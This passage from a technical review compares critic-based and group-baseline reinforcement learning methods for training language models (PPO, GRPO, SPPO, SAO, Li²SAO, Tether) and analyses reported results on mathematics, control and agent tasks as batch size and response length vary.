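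Yu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on worked examples of looking ahead, then applied reinforcement learning with these estimates. The average score in 2048 rose from 3,335 to 4,504, and the average number of boxes placed in Sokoban rose from 0.72 to 0.94. Those gains include whatever ordinary reinforcement learning would have achieved. In direct comparisons, the estimates improved both PPO and GRPO, but the GRPO baseline rewarded only the immediate result of each move, so almost any information about the rest of the game should help.

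With so many games per position, the estimates have very little variance, but they measure a position's value for a random player, and more sampling doesn't bring that closer to its value for the model. Suppose a policy that takes little compute to run solves the two-route problem 20% of the time after route A and 30% after route B, perhaps because A calls for algebra that it can't do. The difference between its values gives A an advantage of −0.05, and training moves the model towards B, the worse route for it, as it did with the reversed critic at λ = 0. The danger is smaller in 2048, because a board with plenty of free space is good for weak and skilled players alike.

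A random policy is useless for written reasoning because random tokens almost never lead to a correct answer, so every prefix would get a value of about zero. A small language model could generate the continuations instead. By the baseline rule, subtracting its estimate from the reward that the response actually earned adds no bias. This provides a baseline that is updated at each step of the response, but it gives up VinePPO's main benefit, which is that it averages the outcome itself.

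## Critics with one response per prompt, and mixed baselines

VinePPO and the tree methods sample far more text per prompt than GRPO does. Other researchers sample only one response per prompt and use a critic for the baseline.

### What groups cost

GRPO can't compute an advantage until every response in the group has finished. In synchronous training this hardly matters, because the whole batch has to wait for its slowest response anyway. In *asynchronous* training, some processors generate responses continuously while others update the policy with whatever has arrived. Finished responses that could otherwise be used right away then have to wait for the rest of their group.

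Suppose nine in ten responses take 4 minutes and the rest take 40. A group of eight has a 57% chance of containing at least one slow response, in which case the fast ones wait another 36 minutes. If the trainer updates the policy every 4 minutes, the fast responses are nine updates out of date when it uses them. *Li²SAO* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that the probability ratio in PPO's objective only partly corrects for this, because it accounts for the old policy's choice of each token but not for the prefixes that the old policy reached.

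Waiting takes more time in agent tasks, where the model works through many rounds of commands and results. *PEARL* (2026) reports that generation took 81.8% of the total time when an 8-billion-parameter model trained on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, even though generation had four times as many processors as training.

Each attempt may also need its own sandbox, an isolated copy of the software project where the model can edit files and run tests. Sixteen groups of eight responses need as many sandboxes as 128 single responses, but each group also needs eight identical starting points, which some settings can't supply. A live user, for instance, makes a request once and reacts to one answer.

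### SPPO: learning only the prompt's value

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SPPO*, train a critic to predict the value of the prompt and nothing else. Every token of the response gets the same advantage,

$$\hat A = R - \hat V(x),$$

and the critic learns from the outcomes with a cross-entropy loss. Sequence-level PPO (SPPO) is therefore GRPO with a learned number in place of the group mean, or PPO at λ = 1 with $\hat V(x)$ in place of $\hat V(s_t)$. The prediction doesn't depend on the response, so it adds no bias, however inaccurate it is.

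Wang and colleagues describe SPPO as treating the whole response as one action. Its gradient still contains a score for every token, and the noise from these scores can grow with the response's length, so the paper's claim that the variance no longer depends on length is wrong.

SPPO avoids the critic's errors at later prefixes, but it no longer assigns credit within the response. In the two-route problem, this nearly triples the mean squared weight after the first step, even with exact values. The practical loss may be smaller, because the critics researchers have measured hardly tracked changes within a response.

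The learned value should also be compared with the group mean. A group of eight estimates the prompt's value with a standard error of 0.19 when the success rate is 0.5, and only 0.04 when it is 0.01. Wang and colleagues tested their critic on 200 held-out prompts, sampling the policy 64 times on each, and found a correlation of 0.64 between predicted and actual success rates. Most prompts had success rates near 0 or 1, but the critic predicted about 0.5 for the hardest and 0.8 for the easiest.

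A prediction of 0.5 is too high for hard prompts and weakens the signal from a rare success, although they argue that this low prediction ensures a strong one. The success gets an advantage of 0.5, when an exact prediction would give it almost 1. Each failure on the same prompt gets −0.5 instead of nearly 0, which adds noise. With a group baseline, eight failures on the prompt would each get an advantage of 0.

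The experiments used two models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on five mathematics benchmarks. ReMax, like RLOO, has no critic.

| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 44.96 | 52.49 |
| PPO, λ = 1 | 44.06 | 56.44 |
| ReMax | 46.74 | 57.09 |
| RLOO | 46.15 | 57.02 |
| GRPO, groups of 8 | 47.08 | 57.44 |
| SPPO | 48.06 | 58.11 |
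| SPPO with a 1.5B critic | – | 58.56 |

SPPO matches GRPO in this comparison, but the claim that it surpasses GRPO on most benchmarks doesn't hold. It scored higher on two of the five benchmarks with the smaller model and on one with the larger. Most of its lead in average scores comes from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems.

PPO is a weak baseline in this table. Giving it the cross-entropy loss didn't help, and the team stopped both PPO runs in that test after 500 updates because their scores were falling. Qi and colleagues also saw PPO collapse on the same 1.5B model at λ = 1, but they fixed it by changing the clipping rule. Nobody has compared SPPO with a critic-based method that includes such fixes.

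The main benefit is speed. With the 7B model, SPPO reached its best score in about 22 hours on four H100 processors, and Wang and colleagues report a 5.9x speedup over GRPO. Both methods used a batch size of 512. In the verl training library, which the paper used, batch size counts prompts, so GRPO presumably generated eight times as many responses per update. If so, part of the speedup comes from generating fewer responses, and GRPO could have matched SPPO's number by using 64 prompts.

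Using a small critic in SPPO cut peak memory from 91.5% to 78.7% of capacity without reducing accuracy. By contrast, a single 1.7-billion-parameter critic failed to guide a 14-billion-parameter policy in the AsyPPO experiments, where it had to estimate a value for every prefix. Estimating only how hard a prompt is may be easier for a small network, although the size gap between critic and policy was also smaller in SPPO.

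### SAO: single responses in asynchronous training

Single-rollout asynchronous optimization (SAO) keeps a critic that estimates the value of every prefix of a response. Each response goes into training as soon as it finishes. Hou, Li and colleagues (*Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) designed SAO for agents, and developers have used it to train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters.

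The policy may change several times while generating one response, so SAO stores each token's probability when it is generated. The training code divides the current probability by the stored one and drops the token if the ratio falls outside a fixed range (0.7 to 6 in the mathematics runs). Unlike PPO's clipping, this mask also drops tokens whose probability has moved in the opposite direction to the one the advantage favors.

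Several changes help the critic keep up with the policy:

- It takes two gradient steps on each batch, while the policy takes one.
- Its attention layers stay frozen during reinforcement learning, because they had caused most of its unusually large gradients. Only the other layers learn.
- It starts from extensive pretraining on outcomes, which Hou and colleagues call essential.

The code must still compute a batch's advantages before the critic trains on it.

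SAO also changes GAE for text the policy didn't write, such as the output of a program. It skips those tokens and compares the critic's prediction at the end of one action with its prediction at the start of the next. The next prediction still depends on what the program printed, so the randomness of the environment remains, although Hou and colleagues say skipping filters it out. When λ is below 1, skipping prevents a long printout from shrinking the reward's weight. At λ = 1, it has no effect on the advantages.

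The comparison used Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each update used 128 prompts with one response each for SAO, and 16 prompts with eight responses each for GRPO. Responses could be up to 128,000 tokens long. SAO used VAPO's length formula with α = 1.5 to set the policy's λ, so the reward keeps about half its weight at the first token. The model could run Python on the four mathematics benchmarks, and the scores are percentages.

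| Method | AIME 2025 | BeyondAIME | HMMT 2025 | IMO-AnswerBench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 80.4 | 53.3 | 75.2 | 53.3 | 23.0 |
| GRPO | 84.2 | 54.8 | 76.0 | 55.8 | – |
| GRPO with SAO's mask | 93.5 | 70.8 | 84.0 | 70.0 | 27.0 |
| SAO with the mask only | 94.2 | 71.5 | 86.7 | 71.3 | – |
| SAO | 97.3 | 74.8 | 88.3 | 74.0 | 29.8 |

Ordinary GRPO collapsed after about 160 updates, so its row gives the last scores before the collapse. Most of SAO's lead over it comes from the mask, which works just as well with groups. When both methods use the mask, SAO leads by about four points on mathematics. The fourth row apparently combines single responses with an ordinary critic. If so, switching from groups to single responses gained only 0.7 to 2.7 points, and the improvements to the critic gained the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, the lead of 2.8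 points is 14 problems out of 500, which chance could explain.

SAO and GRPO with the mask performed about equally for roughly 400 updates, after which SAO did better. Around the same point, taking two critic steps began to give clearly higher explained variance than taking one. Taking only one step lowered the final score by 2.3 points on AIME and 5.0 on BeyondAIME. Training all the critic's layers lowered it by 6.7 points on AIME but only 0.3 on BeyondAIME.

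Some of the ablation figures are hard to reconcile. A run with VAPO's method and no mask scored 91.3 on AIME, although it collapsed after about 90 updates. SAO reached only 89.8 after 400 updates.

The team also tried replacing the critic with the average of the last eight rewards for the same prompt. This baseline is valid and needs no group, but the trained model scored 79.8 on AIME, slightly below its score before training. An outdated average makes the gradient noisier without biasing it, so it is surprising that the policy learned almost nothing. Something else may have gone wrong in that run.

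Hou and colleagues also tested whether the critic should estimate one value per turn of the conversation instead of one per token. After 400 updates, the better of two per-turn versions scored 87.3 on AIME and 62.8 on BeyondAIME, compared with 89.8 and 66.8 for token-level values. This is modest evidence that finer credit helps in agent tasks, where SPPO would give every turn the same credit.

### Starting without a pretrained critic

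The pretrained critic behind SAO isn't public. Bai and colleagues reproduced the method without it, called their version LiSAO, and compared it with GRPO on Qwen3-4B. They then built Li²SAO, which starts with eight responses per prompt and later switches once to one response per prompt. The table shows average accuracy, in percent, on the AIME problems from 2024 to 2026.

| Method | Text only, update 100 | Text only, update 500 | With Python, update 100 | With Python, update 500 |
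|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 35.1 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 61.8 |
| LiSAO | 25.2 | 61.9 | 45.4 | 63.2 |
| Li²SAO | 42.5 | 67.0 | 52.2 | 64.6 |

Bai and colleagues conclude that group baselines suit single-turn reasoning and learned critics suit tool use. The final differences between GRPO and LiSAO are under two points on 90 problems, which is only weak evidence for that conclusion. LiSAO's early deficit is much clearer.

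LiSAO trained its critic alone for ten updates before policy training began. At that point, the critic's explained variance was about −3 in the text-only runs and −5 in the runs with Python, where its average squared error was about 1.5. If the rewards were 0 and 1, as in the paper's analysis, an average squared error above 1 means that some predictions fell outside that range. Bounding the critic's output, as Qi and colleagues do, would probably have made the start less damaging. Their method, BPCO, needed only 15 iterations of critic warm-up in its comparisons with GRPO.

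During Li²SAO's first phase, the policy uses GRPO's advantages while the critic learns to predict $R_i - \bar R$, the reward minus the group mean. This stops the critic from lowering its loss just by learning which prompts are hard. But it also means the critic's predictions are off when it has to switch to predicting the full reward. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.9, it has learned to output 0 at the start of the response and now needs to output 0.9.

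Li²SAO can't switch before update 60, and until then it computes the policy's advantages just as GRPO does. Its 7.4-point lead over GRPO at update 100 in the text-only runs therefore either arose in the at most 40 updates after the switch or came from chance or another difference between the runs.

### Tether: a weighted average of two baselines

A trainer that already samples groups can use both baselines at once. Tether, the second method in *Le Critique*, takes a weighted average of the leave-one-out baseline $b_i$ and the critic's prediction:

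$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,b_i + \rho\,\hat V(s_{i,t}), \qquad \hat A_{i,t} = R_i - b_{i,t}.$$

Training starts at ρ = 0, with the group baseline alone. After each update, the code finds the ρ that would have predicted that batch's rewards with the smallest squared error. With enough data, this is

$$\rho^* = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(R_i - b_i)(\hat V(s_{i,t}) - b_i)\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat V(s_{i,t}) - b_i)^2\big]},$$

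limited to the range from 0 to 1. The code smooths the result over many batches and uses it for the next one.

Mixing two baselines can give a better baseline than either alone. If their errors are equally large and uncorrelated, each gets a weight of 0.5, and the mixture has half the mean squared error of either one.

The mixture adds no bias as long as nothing in it depends on the response it scores. The group part must leave out the response's own reward, the critic must not have trained on the response yet, and ρ must come from earlier batches. The advantage must also use the actual reward, as it does at λ = 1.

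*Le Critique* compared Tether with the group mean and with an ordinary critic, using the same number of responses for each. The tasks were the three from its experiments on privileged critics, plus MiniF2F, where the model writes formal mathematical proofs and gets up to three attempts with feedback from a proof checker. Tether earned higher final rewards than the ordinary critic on all four tasks. It beat the group mean on Reasoning Gym and MiniF2F, matched it on CodeIO and did worse on Sudoku. Tether requires both generating a group of responses and training a critic.

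### Is explained variance the right switch?

According to *Le Critique*, EVPO computes the critic's explained variance against the actual rewards in each batch, then uses only the critic if the result is positive and only the group mean otherwise. *Le Critique* compares the two rules only in theory, and suggests that EVPO may do better when batches are too small to estimate ρ reliably or when the critic changes quickly.

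EVPO's rule uses a batch's own rewards to choose that batch's baseline, which breaks the independence condition. The resulting bias should be small, because one response rarely changes the sign of the explained variance in a large batch. Using the previous batch's explained variance would remove this bias.

A threshold of zero is a more serious problem, because it compares the critic with a constant baseline instead of the group mean that would replace the critic. Suppose half of the prompts have a success rate of 0.8 and half have 0.2. The rewards then have a variance of 0.25. A leave-one-out baseline from groups of eight leaves a variance of $\tfrac{8}{7} \times 0.16 = 0.183$, so its explained variance is 0.27. A critic with an explained variance of 0.1 would pass EVPO's test although it is the worse baseline. The rule also ignores constant errors. A critic that is 0.3 too high everywhere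 has the same explained variance as one without that error, but it adds 0.09 to the mean squared weight. Tether's squared-error fit avoids both problems.

LiSAO's text-only runs fit this criticism. The critic's explained variance rose to zero by about update 30, but the policy began to fall behind GRPO around update 50. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the task, since a single solution offers a critic little structure to exploit. The critic may instead have been a worse baseline than the mean of eight responses, because its explained variance had only just passed zero.

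Neither rule tests whether the critic can distinguish good steps from bad ones. As the earlier example with easy and hard prompts showed, a critic can have high explained variance by predicting only how hard each prompt is. If those predictions were exact, Tether would give the critic a weight of 1, because it would provide the value that the group mean estimates, without the sampling noise. That weight is right at λ = 1, because the less noisy baseline is better. With a lower λ, the differences between the critic's predictions must also be accurate, and neither explained variance nor ρ measures that.

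Li²SAO uses a stricter test. It subtracts the group mean from each reward before computing explained variance, so a critic that captures only prompt difficulty scores zero. It also checks how often the critic gives a correct response a higher value than a wrong one to the same prompt. The switch happens after ten consecutive updates in which smoothed explained variance is above 0.2 and the critic ranks more than 65% of pairs correctly, or after 150 updates if those conditions haven't been met.

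However, both checks use only the critic's prediction at the last token, when the response usually already contains the answer. Wang and colleagues plotted an ordinary PPO critic that separated correct from wrong responses only near the end. Such a critic could pass Li²SAO's test and still give no useful credit to earlier steps.

Tether's Sudoku result suggests that predicting rewards well isn't always enough, even at λ = 1. Sudoku had the highest ρ of the four tasks, so the critic added the most to the group mean's predictions there, but the policy still did worse than with the group mean alone. One possible reason is that a single ρ covers all positions. Judging a nearly full grid is easy, so late tokens may raise ρ even though the critic is unreliable in the early moves. *Le Critique* proposes fitting a separate ρ for each range of positions but doesn't test it.

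## When each method wins: batch size, response length and compute

Tether and Li²SAO adjust how much they rely on a critic during training, but a developer has to decide beforehand whether to build one. Published comparisons are a poor guide to that decision because most test one batch size in one domain and change several things at once. VAPO and SAO beat GRPO partly through changes to the policy's loss that would also work without a critic. In DeepSeek-R1's comparison, PPO's result depended on the choice of λ.

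Changing the batch size alone could reverse a result, as it did in the first section's example of a faulty critic. Wei and colleagues point out that VAPO used 512 responses per update and SAO used 128, so neither result is strong evidence of what happens at other batch sizes. They therefore varied the batch size, the amount of bootstrapping and the task together in more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models.

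### The matched comparison

Within each setting, both methods start from the same policy, use the same number of responses per update and maximize the same masked objective, with only the advantages differing. GRPO usually divides its batch into groups of 16 responses per prompt, while PPO draws one response per prompt. PPO's critic trains on actual outcomes, and the policy's λ follows VAPO's length formula with α at 0.1 (heavy bootstrapping), 0.5 or 1.5 (light bootstrapping).

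| | Control tasks | Mathematics | Terminal agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Small network | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3.5-4B |
| Longest attempt | 5, 25 or 200 actions | 4,096 tokens | 65,536 tokens, 64 turns |
| Batch sizes | 4 to 65,536 | 4 to 4,096 | 128 to 2,048 |
| Updates per run | 5,000 | 800 | 200 |
| Repeated runs | 5 | 3 | 1 |

The control tasks are Pendulum, where the policy swings up a pole, and HalfCheetah, where it makes a simulated two-legged body run. Both normally give a reward after every action, but the team delayed all the reward until the end to imitate an outcome reward. The terminal agent types commands into a sandbox, and hidden tests grade the result.

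A method "leads" if its average score is higher than the other's by more than twice the standard error of the difference. Anything closer counts as a tie.

### Alignment and noise scale

Squared error includes errors in both the length and the direction of a gradient estimate. Optimizers such as AdamW are largely unaffected by the length, so Wei and colleagues compare directions instead. By this measure, GRPO's factor of $(G-1)/G$ is harmless because it changes only the length. The bias of the first section's faulty critic is also harmless, since it only shortened the gradient of a single parameter. In a network with millions of parameters, however, a critic that misjudges some steps more than others can also change the gradient's direction.

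Two numbers describe each estimator. Its *alignment* $c$ is the cosine of the angle between its average gradient $\mu$ and the true gradient $g$. Its *noise scale* $\nu$ is the variance contributed by one response, divided by the squared length of $\mu$.

We can now estimate how well a batch of $B$ responses points in the right direction. The batch gradient is $\mu$ plus noise. On average, its component along the true gradient is $c\,\|\mu\|$, because the noise averages out. Its expected squared length is $\|\mu\|^2(1 + \nu/B)$, because the noise adds length. Dividing the component by the typical length gives

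$$\mathbb{E}\,[\cos] \approx \frac{c}{\sqrt{1 + \nu/B}}.$$

The formula is approximate because the average of a ratio generally differs from the ratio of the averages. It is accurate when the length of the batch gradient varies little between batches. As the batch grows, the cosine approaches $c$ but can't exceed it.

To find where the two methods are equally good, set their squared cosines equal and multiply out the fractions:

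$$c_{\text{PPO}}^2\,(B + \nu_{\text{GRPO}}) = c_{\text{GRPO}}^2\,(B + \nu_{\text{PPO}}).$$

Solving for $B$ gives the crossover batch size:

$$B^* = \frac{r\,\nu_{\text{GRPO}} - \nu_{\text{PPO}}}{1 - r}, \qquad r = \Big(\frac{c_{\text{PPO}}}{c_{\text{GRPO}}}\Big)^2.$$

Suppose heavily bootstrapped PPO has an alignment of 0.8 and a noise scale of 100, and GRPO has an alignment of 1 and a noise scale of 400. The two methods perform equally well at a batch size of $(0.64 \times 400 - 100)/(1 - 0.64) \approx 433$ responses. The table also includes a lightly bootstrapped PPO with an alignment of 0.95 and a noise scale of 200.

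| Batch size | PPO, heavy bootstrapping | PPO, light bootstrapping | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 128 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| 433 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 2,048 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Very large | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

In very small batches, GRPO needs about 2.6 responses to match one response from PPO with heavy bootstrapping. Beyond 711 responses, GRPO's expected cosine is above 0.8, which heavily bootstrapped PPO can't reach at any batch size. With light bootstrapping, GRPO doesn't overtake PPO until about 1,650 responses, and the two methods are still almost level at 2,048.

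At λ = 1 the critic is only a baseline, so PPO's alignment is also 1. If the critic also reduces gradient noise more than the group mean does, the two curves get closer as batch size grows but don't cross, so GRPO never overtakes PPO. By this account, large batches are a reason to avoid bootstrapping from an imperfect critic, but not to avoid using one as a baseline.

### Why longer responses may need larger batches

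The first section's variance bound for plain REINFORCE, $C\,T$ for a response of $T$ tokens, leads to a bound on the noise scale when we divide by the squared length of the true gradient:

$$\nu \le \frac{C\,T}{\|g\|^2} - 1.$$

So the noise scale grows at most in proportion to response length under three assumptions: the total reward stays between 0 and 1 however long the response is, the limit $C$ on the expected squared length of a token's score does not depend on $T$, and the true gradient does not shrink as responses get longer. If the noise scales of both methods grew in proportion to response length, the crossover would too. In the example, responses ten times as long would raise it from 433 to about 4,330.

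The bound doesn't cover GRPO's group baseline, PPO's bootstrapping or the averaging over tokens that many trainers use. Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale directly in the control tasks:

| Actions per attempt | 5 | 25 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 13 | 447 | 533 |
| HalfCheetah | 144 | 1,949 | 4,032 |

The noise scale rose with length in both tasks, but not proportionally. Going from 5 to 25 actions multiplied it by 14 in HalfCheetah and 34 in Pendulum, while going from 25 to 200 only doubled it in HalfCheetah and barely changed it in Pendulum. The bound allows such jumps because it is loose. For HalfCheetah with 200 actions, the bound is about 50 million based on the paper's figures, over 10,000 times GRPO's actual noise scale. Much of that gap arises because the bound assumes no baseline, and without one the noise mostly reflects the average reward. The bound is a reason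 to test longer tasks, but it can't predict how large a batch they need.

### Results in control tasks

For each outcome, the table shows the smallest batch size at which it held and kept holding at every larger size tested. The largest batch sizes tested were 4,096 for 5 actions, 16,384 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200 actions.

| Task and number of actions | Against PPO with α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 1.5 |
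|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | Tie at 16,384 | PPO still leads |
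| HalfCheetah, 200 | No PPO lead from 256, tie at the end | PPO still leads | PPO still leads |

Longer attempts and lighter bootstrapping both delay or remove GRPO's lead, as expected from the account. HalfCheetah is also less favorable to GRPO than Pendulum at every length. This is consistent with HalfCheetah's higher noise scale, although the two tasks differ in many other ways.

To test the explanation, the team froze policies during training and estimated the true gradient for each one from about two million attempts. They measured each estimator's $c$ and $\nu$ at the largest batch size, then used the formula to predict the cosine at smaller ones. The predictions were close, with a median error of 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, PPO's alignment was below GRPO's in every comparison, and heavy bootstrapping reduced alignment more as training went on.

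PPO had the lower noise scale in only 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, using the critic as the baseline made the gradient at least as noisy as using the mean of 16 attempts. A poor critic could explain why GRPO overtakes even lightly bootstrapped PPO on short tasks, where bootstrapping adds little bias.

Even when the cosine can be predicted well, it may not determine how well training goes. In HalfCheetah with 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale of about 4,000 implies an expected cosine of 0.97 with 65,536 attempts per update. That leaves PPO little room for a better direction, yet lightly bootstrapped PPO still scored higher. A small difference may add up over 5,000 updates, or the noise may be worse near the end of training, which the average doesn't show. The two methods also lead the policy through different states, which measurements at a frozen policy can't capture.

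*Group Policy Gradient* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study, found a similar crossover between PPO and a group baseline that averages over parallel attempts at each time step. After 200 rounds of training in HalfCheetah with its ordinary rewards, PPO was ahead with four parallel attempts (1,346 to 1,032) but far behind with 128 (1,517 to 2,774). The lead also switched from PPO to the group baseline in LunarLander, a spacecraft-landing task. However, the team reused standard PPO settings throughout, and PPO's HalfCheetah score fell from 1,346 with four attempts to 736 with 16. More data shouldn't normally make the policy worse, so part of the gap at 128 may come from settings that no longer suited the batch.

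In *Learning Without Critics?*, de Oliveira, Frujeri and colleagues (2025) are much more favorable to critics, concluding that they remain essential for long tasks. PPO clearly beat GRPO and every other critic-free baseline in four of five classical control tasks. The exception was CartPole, a short balancing task. But all of these runs used small batches, with eight parallel environments, and Wei and colleagues would also expect PPO to lead at that batch size.

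The comparison also gave PPO other advantages:

- PPO updated after every 128 steps in each environment, while GRPO waited for full episodes. A HalfCheetah episode lasts 1,000 steps, so PPO made about eight times as many updates from the same million steps.
- PPO discounted future rewards at 0.99 per step and GRPO did not discount them. GRPO learned nothing in HalfCheetah with that setting but made progress with a discount factor of 0.9.
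- Rewards arrived throughout each episode, and GRPO gave every action credit for the whole total, including rewards from before the action. With a single reward at the end, this source of noise disappears.

De Oliveira and colleagues also found that groups of eight did better than larger ones, and suspect this was because their groups mixed unrelated episodes. That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues formed groups from parallel environments in much the same way and did best with 128. The difference may be that Chen and colleagues used a separate baseline for each time step.

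### Results in mathematics

For mathematics, Wei and colleagues trained on 10,000 problems that a related model could solve some of the time. The table shows average accuracy (%) on five test benchmarks. Before training, the model scored 20.0.

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.1 | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
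| 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
| 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |

The best PPO variant leads GRPO by 2.7 points with four responses per update and by 1.9 with 16. GRPO matches or beats every PPO variant at the two largest batch sizes. Heavy bootstrapping does well in small batches but falls behind as batches grow, ending 1.2 to 2 points below GRPO.

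PPO's largest lead is at a batch size of four responses, which nobody would choose in practice. At that size, GRPO can only compare two attempts at each of two problems, and on average at least half of such pairs have identical rewards. A more useful result is the one at 256 responses, where PPO with α = 0.5 leads by 0.8 points. The difference is small but consistent across the three runs. DeepSeek-R1 used 512 responses per update, which is between 256 and 1,024, where the two methods tie.

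Ties at the largest batches are also weaker evidence that the methods are equally good, because test scores hardly rose between batch sizes of 1,024 and 4,096. Two methods can tie because their gradients are equally good or because both have learned most of what this model can learn from these problems. Scores were still rising on 500 held-out problems of the same kind as the training data. With the largest batch, PPO with α = 1.5 reached 57.5 on those problems and GRPO reached 56.8, which is a PPO lead by the paper's own criterion.

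PPO's critic saw the reference answer and a worked solution, but this seems to have mattered little. Hiding them changed the held-out score by at most 0.9 points at any batch size and the test average by at most 0.3, even though seeing them raised the critic's explained variance at the last token from 0.53 to 0.97. The critics with and without this information were almost equally good near the start of a response, and by the last token there are no choices left for a better value estimate to improve.

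### Results with agents

The terminal results below are averages over Terminal-Bench 2.1 and TB-Lite, two sets of command-line tasks. Scores on 500 held-out training tasks are in brackets. The starting model scored 18.0 (35.0).

| Batch size | GRPO | PPO, α = 0.5 | PPO, α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 29.1 (52.7) | 33.8 (56.1) | 32.0 (58.1) |
| 512 | 32.9 (61.5) | 37.5 (66.6) | 38.8 (62.3) |
| 2,048 | 38.9 (70.8) | 39.1 (69.7) | 38.5 (69.5) |

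PPO leads by up to 5.9 points at the two smaller batch sizes, and the methods tie at 2,048. The GRPO baseline doesn't appear to be weak. For comparison, TMax-4B, a model with the same number of parameters released by the creators of the training tasks, scored 30.3 on the same tests.

The 5.9-point lead is doubtful. PPO with α = 1.5 achieved it at 512 responses, but led GRPO by only 0.8 points on the held-out training tasks. PPO with α = 0.5 led by about five points on both measures, which is more convincing. The team made only one training run per setting, and the standard errors reflect repeated tests of the same trained model, so differences of a few points could still come from chance variation in training.

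The agent's critic also had access to the hidden tests and the correct final state. Wei and colleagues did not test a critic without this information on the agent's tasks, so the finding of no harm in mathematics may not carry over. A critic with access to the tests might evaluate a half-finished software task far better than one without it.

GRPO needed 2,048 responses to match lightly bootstrapped PPO in the terminal tasks, but only 256 to 1,024 in mathematics. Longer attempts could explain the difference, but the two settings also differ in their models, data and number of turns, and the agent trained asynchronously. Only the control experiments isolate the effect of length.

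*Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) independently compares GRPO, ordinary PPO and turn-PPO on agents that shop on a simulated website (WebShop) or solve the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Turn-PPO treats everything the model writes in one turn as a single action. Its critic predicts a value only at the start of each turn, and the whole turn shares one advantage. The table gives average rewards.

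| Task and model | GRPO | PPO per token | PPO per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B without thinking | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop, Qwen3-1.7B with thinking | Collapsed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-3B | Collapsed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban, Qwen2.5-7B | Collapsed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

PPO was more stable than GRPO on WebShop, but the GRPO runs that didn't collapse did about as well as ordinary PPO. Each gradient step used only 64 attempts, a batch size at which the terminal results might suggest PPO would win. WebShop purchases take about ten actions at most, so the task may be too short for a critic to help much.

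Li and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by not dividing by the standard deviation, removing the drift penalty and using more questions with fewer attempts each. The last change delayed the collapse, but nothing prevented it. They conclude that the collapse is a fundamental limitation of GRPO on tasks with many turns. In SAO's experiments, however, a stricter mask on the probability ratios was enough to keep GRPO stable, which counts against that conclusion. The Turn-PPO experiments used ordinary clipping and did not test such a mask.

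Turn-PPO's gains are also hard to attribute to turn-level credit alone, because the method clips whole turns at once and can use a lower λ. The lower λ is possible because a response has far fewer turns than tokens. At λ = 0.9, the final reward has a weight of 0.39 nine turns earlier, but effectively zero nine hundred tokens earlier. In SAO's experiments, one value per token worked better than one per turn. Sokoban may suit turn-level values unusually well, because each turn ends in moves on a board whose state the critic can evaluate.

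### The learning rate

Wei and colleagues kept the policy's learning rate at $10^{-6}$ for every language-model run, from 4 responses per update to 4,096. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* that a fixed learning rate can distort comparisons between batch sizes, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient and so lets the optimizer safely take larger steps. For the Adam optimizer, theory suggests raising the learning rate in proportion to the square root of the batch size.

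They tested this rule with GRPO on a model with 30 billion parameters. At batch sizes from 512 to 8,192 responses per update, accuracy depended almost entirely on the total number of responses so far. At 16,384 and above, the model needed about 60% more responses to reach the same accuracy. PPO on another model followed the same pattern from 256 to 2,048 responses per update and departed from it at 4,096.

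Doubling GRPO's batch from 1,024 to 2,048 without changing the learning rate meant the run needed 67% more responses to reach the target accuracy. Accuracy was measured only at intervals, so the true increase could be as low as 50%. Keeping the learning rate fixed loses much of the benefit of a larger batch.

The exact crossover points between PPO and GRPO are uncertain because the learning rate wasn't tuned separately for each method and batch size. This doesn't invalidate the comparisons at a given batch size, where both methods used the same rate and saw the same number of responses. At small batch sizes, too high a rate does more harm when gradients are noisy, and GRPO's are usually noisier, so separate tuning might shrink PPO's early lead. No independent group has yet repeated the matched comparison, and a replication should start with this tuning.

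The results on batch size also agree with the cosine formula about when the methods' ranking can change. While the batch is much smaller than both noise scales, the cosine grows with the square root of the batch size for both methods, so their ranking stays the same. Unless the methods were nearly equal to begin with, the ranking can change only when batches are large enough that noise no longer dominates. If larger models on harder problems have noise scales in the thousands, as the results of Li and colleagues suggest, PPO's lead may last to larger batches than it did with a 3-billion-parameter model.

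### What a critic costs

A critic reduces the number of responses needed but takes processor time to train. Wei and colleagues estimated each run's total processor time in H100 hours, counting generation, training and copying the updated policy to the machines that generate responses.

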